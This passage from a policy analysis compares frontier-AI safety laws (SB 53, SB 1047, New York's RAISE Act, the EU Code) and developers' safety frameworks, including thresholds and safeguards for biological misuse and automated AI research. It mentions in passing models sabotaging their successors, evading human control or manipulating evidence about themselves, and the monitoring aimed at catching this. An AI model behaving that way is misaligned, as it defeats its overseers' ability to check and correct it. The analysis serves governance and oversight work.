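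Now suppose that no available filter passes the first developer's test. That developer has to hold its model back, because it has written a default rule for itself. The second developer can install the best filter it has and release the model. SB 53 supplies no default rule of its own. A developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, but the Act does not make release depend on the result. (Singer and Phillips-Robins read the Act as requiring a company to explain why it believes its mitigations are adequate, which is somewhat more than the text demands.)

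SB 53 leaves existing duties in place, so other California laws may still set limits. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes.

### Whose standards?

The first item on the list requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This could have brought in outside expertise, but the Act doesn't list any standards or put anyone in charge of deciding which ones count. Following a standard also doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, whereas in the EU it would.

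A developer could therefore adopt an established standard for information security and explain that it found none for filtering a model's answers about biology. There may well be none. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the Act for aligning with existing standards instead of creating its own, but observes that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. If so, developers may have few standards to incorporate for the risks the Act mainly addresses.

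"Industry-consensus best practices" is harder to apply. Suppose four of the five large companies filter biological answers and the fifth only trains its model to refuse. It is unclear whether filtering is then a consensus practice, and the fifth company decides that first, in its own framework. The standard is also somewhat circular, because the companies' frameworks are a main source of evidence about what the industry does. The Legislature found that publishing such frameworks was already an industry best practice.

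GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this reliance on companies as deliberate. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the Act relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. This is reasonable when few safeguards have been proven to work, but the Act gives those bodies no standard for judging a safeguard other than the company's own framework.

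### Changing the promise

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The change can loosen the framework. Suppose the first developer's filter fails its test because one team gets eight usable answers. The developer could raise the limit from one to ten, release the model the next day, and publish the new limit and its reasons four weeks later. The Act appears to allow this, although the Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the old limit until it published the new one. The Act also sets no standard for the justification, so the developer could write that its competitors have released similar models. ARI complains that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, even if this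 makes the public less safe.

Two requirements can make it harder for a developer to weaken a limit quietly. It has to summarise its test results by the day of release, so a careful reader could compare them with the old limit. Its framework must also describe how the company updates it, so the company can, for example, promise that only its board may weaken a limit, and only after outside review. It would then have to follow that procedure, but it is equally free to choose one that makes limits easy to weaken.

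A developer in California has to publish the new framework on its website but, unlike signatories of the EU's Code, doesn't have to send it to any official.

### What developers disclose, and what they may withhold

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so outsiders may have no time to object before launch. Every report must include basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. The report can be part of a "system card", the document that many companies already publish with a new model.

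The enacted version leaves out a requirement that was in the July draft. If a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments it relied on. This would have exposed the cases in which a company proceeded without an adequate safeguard.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it, so large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The July draft would have made them publish these assessments, but the final Act keeps the summaries confidential. Business groups still objected that quarterly reporting was unnecessary, and warned that criminals or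 foreign adversaries might obtain the information.

The Act also bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

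This ban works best when developers make specific claims. A developer that reports one successful attack when its testers achieved twelve has made a false statement, but "we applied appropriate mitigations" would be hard to prove false. In the comments on a forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the required frameworks and reports force them to talk about it. The reply is right about those documents, but companies are still safer not discussing the subject in interviews and blog posts.

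Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an exact account of a filter's weaknesses would help an attacker. But a reader can't tell whether a redacted passage sets a strict limit or no limit at all. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Act doesn't give the state authority to review the redactions.

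### What the state can update

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the Legislature can adopt its recommendations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change these definitions by regulation.

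The Office of Emergency Services' rule-making power concerns incident reports. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text, and does so, counts as complying with California's reporting rules.

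The Act does not authorise any agency to decide how robust a filter has to be, reject a weak framework, or issue a binding list of best practices. If researchers found a much better defence against biological misuse, the state could not use SB 53 to make developers adopt it. It would have to pass a new law or wait for the companies to add the defence to their frameworks. ARI concedes that passing a new law is realistic in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It considers the lack of any power to update the rules a bigger problem for a federal law modelled on SB 53.

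### The bill that set a duty of care

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a stricter approach the year before. His *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm.

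Each developer still had to write its own "safety and security protocol", but the bill set conditions. The protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of care if the developer implemented them successfully. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. The invented case-by-case clause would almost certainly have failed that test. The lax version of the precise clause, with its limit of 40 usable answers, would have been clear enough, but a court could have found it unreasonable.

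SB 1047 did not specify which safeguards were adequate either. Judges would have decided what was reasonable, considering factors such as the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models. The bill also required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from named bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 2027, a state agency would have issued annual guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. Like SB 53, the bill delegated the content of safeguards, but it gave the state a role in shaping them and barred developers from releasing a model if no filter reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

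SB 1047's most specific technical requirement was a "full shutdown" capability. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to stop the training, the model and every derivative under its control. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The open-source objection seems overstated, since the requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee proposed in July 2025 only required a developer to disclose whether it could shut a model down. The enacted text does not mention shutdown.

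Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with the technology. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The message did not mention the duty of care or the shutdown requirement.

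Two of these objections also apply to SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties depend on the developer's revenue, not on where or how anyone uses the model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained in 2025 that SB 53 overlooked risky models from small companies. SB 53 fits Newsom's request for evidence better, since it makes developers publish information that legislators can use later. It also followed the advice of an expert group he convened after the veto.

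Newsom was also under pressure that his veto message does not discuss. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had warned of businesses leaving California and that former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had urged a veto. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition. It is hard to say how much this influenced him. Wiener had defended SB 1047 as a "light-touch" measure in line with promises the companies had already made. A year later Anthropic backed SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, though the earlier bill's central duty of care prescribed no particular technique.

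In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

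## What did New York's RAISE Act keep, drop and leave to a regulator?

New York briefly had a default rule against releasing dangerous models. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying any frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It drops the ban, draws most of its content from California's SB 53, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

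New York governors often settle disputes over a bill by signing the original, after which the legislature passes a "chapter amendment" with the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) relays reports that Hochul threatened a veto unless California's law replaced the whole text. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's own provisions. The first version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so on paper the ban may have applied for about a week.

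### The version that passed in June 2025

The June text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required a large developer to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if they worked. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

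The bill also had requirements that SB 53 lacks. A developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, and could not deploy the model if such a risk remained. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could leave trade secrets out of the public version of the protocol, but the Attorney General could ask to see a version with only the redactions that federal law required.

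In this version, deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The ban could therefore have stopped a company from using a dangerous model to write its own software, even if no customer had access. Under the final law, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party.

### The audit went first

As introduced in March 2025, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have had to publish the audit report, with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General. The bill had lost this requirement by June. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the law Hochul signed in December included the audit, but the text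 she signed only required developers to review their own protocols once a year.

The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill, including the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk. Someone outside the company would therefore have had to judge whether a filter was good enough, though possibly months after the model's release. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the audit. The final law, like SB 53, only requires developers to disclose how much they use outsiders. Illinois has since made an audit compulsory.

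The bill lost two other provisions between March and June. One required a protocol to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it, much as California's SB 1047 would have done. The other protected employees who reported dangers. Bores told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in that section.

### Why the ban mattered

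The model in the earlier example can help with a biological weapon, and its best available filter stops amateurs but not a determined attacker. SB 53 lets the developer release the model if the developer's own framework allows it. The June bill would have required the developer to consider whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, the lack of a better filter would not have excused the release.

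The developer would still have made the first judgement, because no official had to approve a release. But the test was whether deployment "would create" an unreasonable risk, regardless of what the developer believed or had written in its protocol. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a fine, whereas the final Act provides only for fines.

The ban was looser than the rule in the Kalkar case. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and a court might have weighed a model's benefits against its dangers. The Attorney General would also have had trouble acting in time, because developers had to keep their test results but did not have to send them to anyone before release.

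The definition of critical harm had a less obvious weakness. If a human attacker caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if, among other conditions, a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the attacker's conduct. A developer could have argued that no known filter would have stopped the attacker, so the harm did not count. The state could have replied that withholding the model, or giving it only to vetted laboratories, is a safety protocol. If a court had accepted the developer's argument, the ban would have been weakest when no adequate safeguard existed. The March version did not have this problem because it required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

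CSIS uses Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model to show why such a ban matters. No authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model for commercial reasons. CSIS concludes that only a binding regime can guarantee restraint. The ban that New York dropped had gaps, so it would not have guaranteed restraint, but it would have given the state grounds to act against a company that released such a model.

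### "Without adequate specificity"

When Hochul signed the first version, she objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

She had a point, because the bill required "appropriate" safeguards and "reasonable" protections without defining either word. A company whose filter let through one dangerous answer in a thousand could not have known whether it was allowed to release the model.

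The amendment removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards and made the law more specific only about documents. A developer now knows which ten matters its framework has to cover and what to put in a transparency report, but still does not know how well its filter has to work. Lawmakers could have answered Hochul's objection better by keeping the ban and telling a regulator to define unreasonable risk, if the regulator could have found a workable definition.

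Hochul also wanted to match California. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules* quotes her as saying that the law creates a "unified benchmark" among leading tech states while the federal government lags behind. Federal pressure may also have influenced her. Davis Polk (2026) notes that about a week before she signed the first version, President Trump issued an executive order that envisaged lawsuits against the most "onerous" state AI laws.

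The sponsors presented the compromise as a victory. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Senator Andrew Gounardes called it an "enormous win", and the statement said he and Bores had overcome lobbyists and venture capitalists who spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. It listed New York's additions to California's rules, including a dedicated office, more detailed safety plans and faster incident reports, but did not mention the dropped ban.

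The ban was not among the four aims in Bores's original memo either. He wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Of these, the Act kept the safety plan and the incident disclosure.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters, while the New York State Legislature's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that promises to choose mitigations case by case would therefore be harder to defend in New York, though a detailed clause can still be lax there, as in California.

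Some changes made the law stronger. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50 and added the risk that a model evades human control. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and results when they release a model, which the June version did not require.

### Could the new office prescribe safeguards?

The biggest difference from California's law is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Large developers fund the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) through fees, but frontier AI is only part of the office's work. When Hochul proposed it in January 2026, her plan also covered social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to the National Law Review (2026).

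From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the office can ask for more information. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act does not let the office turn a company away because its model is unsafe.

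Section 1429 lets the office make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information" if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send frameworks to the office.

The second sentence covers only information, so a rule that every biological filter must withstand 200 hours of expert attack would have to rest on the first sentence, and would probably fail. The office may implement the Act's provisions, but none of them requires safeguards to be adequate. A developer must describe how it applies mitigations and then do what it has described. The findings mention "due care", as California's do, but create no duty. The legislature had also just repealed a duty to implement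 appropriate safeguards, and a court would probably hesitate to let an office restore it by regulation.

So the office can most likely require disclosures, and these could still put considerable pressure on developers. It might define "in detail" so that developers have to state in their frameworks how long testers attacked each filter, how often they succeeded, and what result would stop a release. The office could not set that threshold itself, but once a developer had published one, the duty to comply with the framework would make it binding until the developer changed it.

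The Act requires developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions, but not to send them to the office. Unless a rule also requires developers to send them, officials may see no more of a framework than the public does, and less than the Attorney General could have seen under the June version.

The office receives the same quarterly summaries on internal use as its Californian counterpart, but in New York a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendment narrowed what counts as an incident. The June version required a developer to report stolen weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Theft now counts on its own only if it results in death or injury, so the office could miss an early warning.

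In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither report mentions a proposed rule on frameworks or safeguards. Davis Polk notes that any rule would first have to go through public notice and comment.

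Hochul has also said that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", similar to the shutdown capability in SB 1047. Under section 1429, the office could probably make developers disclose whether they have one, but requiring them to build one would almost certainly take a new law. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report in which it can recommend such changes.

### Similar procedures, different scope

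New York's final law fits a wider pattern. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that they largely agree on process: developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and mitigate risks. CSIS attributes this agreement partly to the same companies and experts taking part in several negotiations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because other states moved towards it after it became law.

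The EU and the two American laws all address mitigation, but the EU requires developers to reduce risks, while the American laws only hold developers to what they say they do to reduce them.

CSIS found more disagreement about scope, including which companies have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The EU covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. It also covers more models. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 training operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is probably too low, because it includes only models from OpenAI and xAI, and the San Francisco Public Press had identified five companies that SB 53 would cover.

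| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the safeguard?** | The developer; the Code adds detailed security measures and examples of defences against misuse | The developer, in its framework | The developer, in its framework, which must be detailed |
| **What is the test of adequacy?** | The Act sets no level of acceptable risk; under the Code, developers set and justify their own criteria | None beyond the developer's framework | None beyond the developer's framework |
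| **Who can update it?** | The developer can revise its framework; drafters can revise the Code; the Commission may be able to impose common rules | The developer can revise its framework; only the Legislature can add safety duties | The developer can revise its framework; DIGIT can add disclosure rules; new safety duties probably need the legislature |
| **Who checks it?** | The AI Office and, under the Code, outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Attorney General can sue; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries | The Attorney General can sue; DIGIT receives incident reports and risk summaries |
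| **What if no adequate safeguard exists?** | The Act has no explicit rule; under the Code, the developer may not proceed until the risk meets its own criteria | The Act has no rule; the developer's framework may contain one | The legislature removed the ban; the developer's framework may contain a rule |
| **Which models does it cover?** | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations or designated by the Commission | Models above 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only to developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds as California, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York |

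## What safeguards do developers' own frameworks promise?

Developer frameworks are older than the laws that now require them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

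The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked with METR on the original idea, explains that frameworks were supposed to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company would declare in advance that training a model with a certain capability was unsafe without certain safeguards in place. Since the company would want to train that model, it would have a commercial reason to finish the safeguards in time. This was meant to solve the readiness problem, but it depends on the company keeping its promise when the safeguards are late.

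### Voluntary policies and legal documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, is voluntary. The company describes it as its view of what best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which it describes as its framework for legal requirements.

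OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The newer framework has risk tiers for the four risks that the Code requires developers to address. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

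A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy probably falls outside SB 53's duty to comply. The documents can also cover different harms. In Anthropic's voluntary policy, "catastrophic risk" means only the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 200 people might therefore not count under that policy, although it would under SB 53.

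xAI has adapted its own framework to the law. In August 2025, xAI (2025) listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". By December, xAI (2025) was declaring that a new version complied with SB 53, and in the version of 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) also used terms from the EU's Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April.

### Help with a biological weapon

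Anthropic's voluntary policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first when it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second when a well-funded team could use it to develop a new kind of weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise help. The policy concerns weapons whose consequences would be at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

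For the first threshold, Anthropic lists safeguards it already uses, which it calls ASL-3 protections. They include classifiers that filter questions and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Testers look for ways past the classifiers, and the company pays outsiders for each weakness they find. Other measures protect the model's weights. These safeguards are good enough if there is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that test continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

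For the second threshold, Anthropic promises less than it thinks the industry needs. It will extend the same protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers build safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past reliably, but it does not commit to doing so on its own. Meeting this recommendation would probably mean protecting the model's weights at level 4 of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers.

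The model in the earlier example, whose filter does not stop a determined attacker, would not meet Anthropic's recommended standard. Anthropic would have to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could still decide to release the model.

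OpenAI also distinguishes two levels of biological capability. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to novices with some relevant training who want to create a known threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process itself. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, on the advice of an internal group.

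OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not address how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. This omission is serious because "sufficiently" could mean that testers failed to break a filter after trying for a week or after trying for a year.

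Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set its first biological threshold at the point where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The April 2026 revision strengthened the protection of model weights for misuse risks. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

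xAI gave a number. Its August 2025 framework allowed deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is easy to check, but it may not be very safe. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer rarely makes a weapon, so the true risk could be lower or higher. The figure also depends on which queries xAI puts in the test.

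Anthropic's experience with its first threshold somewhat supports planning ahead. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it was building for more dangerous models, including classifiers, monitoring and rapid repair of newly found weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). It activated them as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

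Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy deviations, so its policy allows for lapses. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low".

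### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that automates AI research could bring all the other dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards for them. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a major cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

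In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times more computing power than the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold increase in "effective" scale. Two normal years would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the company achieves that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

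OpenAI's Critical level requires either a research agent of superhuman ability or a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold while remaining far from OpenAI's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework referred to progress "substantially" faster than in the past and gave no number.

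Anthropic's threshold includes a number, unlike its biological ones, but the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, faster progress than would have been possible without AI does not meet the threshold if the overall pace is constant or slowing.

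The safeguards are much less developed than the biological ones. Anthropic's plan for this threshold has four main parts:

- ambitious "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats, suspicious insiders and misbehaving models;
- systematic tests of whether its models have undesirable goals or tendencies;
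- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty together.

The company will also publish its findings in Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert. The last of the four parts has a measurable target, but the others are mostly research or monitoring, with no stated success rate. The policy does not specify how often the logging system may miss a model that is sabotaging its successor, or what evidence would show that a model has no dangerous goals.

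Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are again far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even users backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same applies to malicious employees, including the chief executive. By then AI systems may be producing much of the safety research, so developers should also consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence about themselves.

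If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI instead promises in its framework to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. With this strict default rule, similar to the one in the Kalkar case, OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet know what those safeguards should be. But OpenAI would also write the specification that ends the halt.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

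On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced that threshold.

Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

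The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version called an overall acceleration above two "plausible", although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

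METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement was more about the evidence than the verdict. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it in July. Still, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and the public version gave readers little sense of how close the call was.

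A broader METR assessment, published the same day, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Although that concern is legitimate, the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

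Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

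The filing also shows why acting on expectations is useful. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In early November, it added that this had already happened. By the time test results show a faster trend, the research behind it is complete, and safeguards that should have accompanied that research are late. Zinner notes that the filing does not disclose which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

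### What the threshold required

The policy called for the four kinds of work described above and for reports on them, but it did not require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. Anthropic had already begun some of this work. It had launched the moonshot security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also reached its testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological classifiers. This work helped prepare the company for a threshold that it declared met five weeks after reaching the testing goal. Better testing only helps, however, if the company can also repair the weaknesses it finds.

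Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the AI-research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met but did not attribute this to any released model, so it is unclear when the requirement takes effect. The company wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

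Anthropic does promise to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

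Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. That may be the most dangerous situation, and it is also the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Anthropic's earlier promise was much firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation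 had not yet arisen.

This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't make the world safe if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But every company can make the same argument by pointing to the others. A company that can proceed whenever its rivals do also has much less reason to finish its safeguards in time.

OpenAI had already adopted a more limited exception. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk landscape had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

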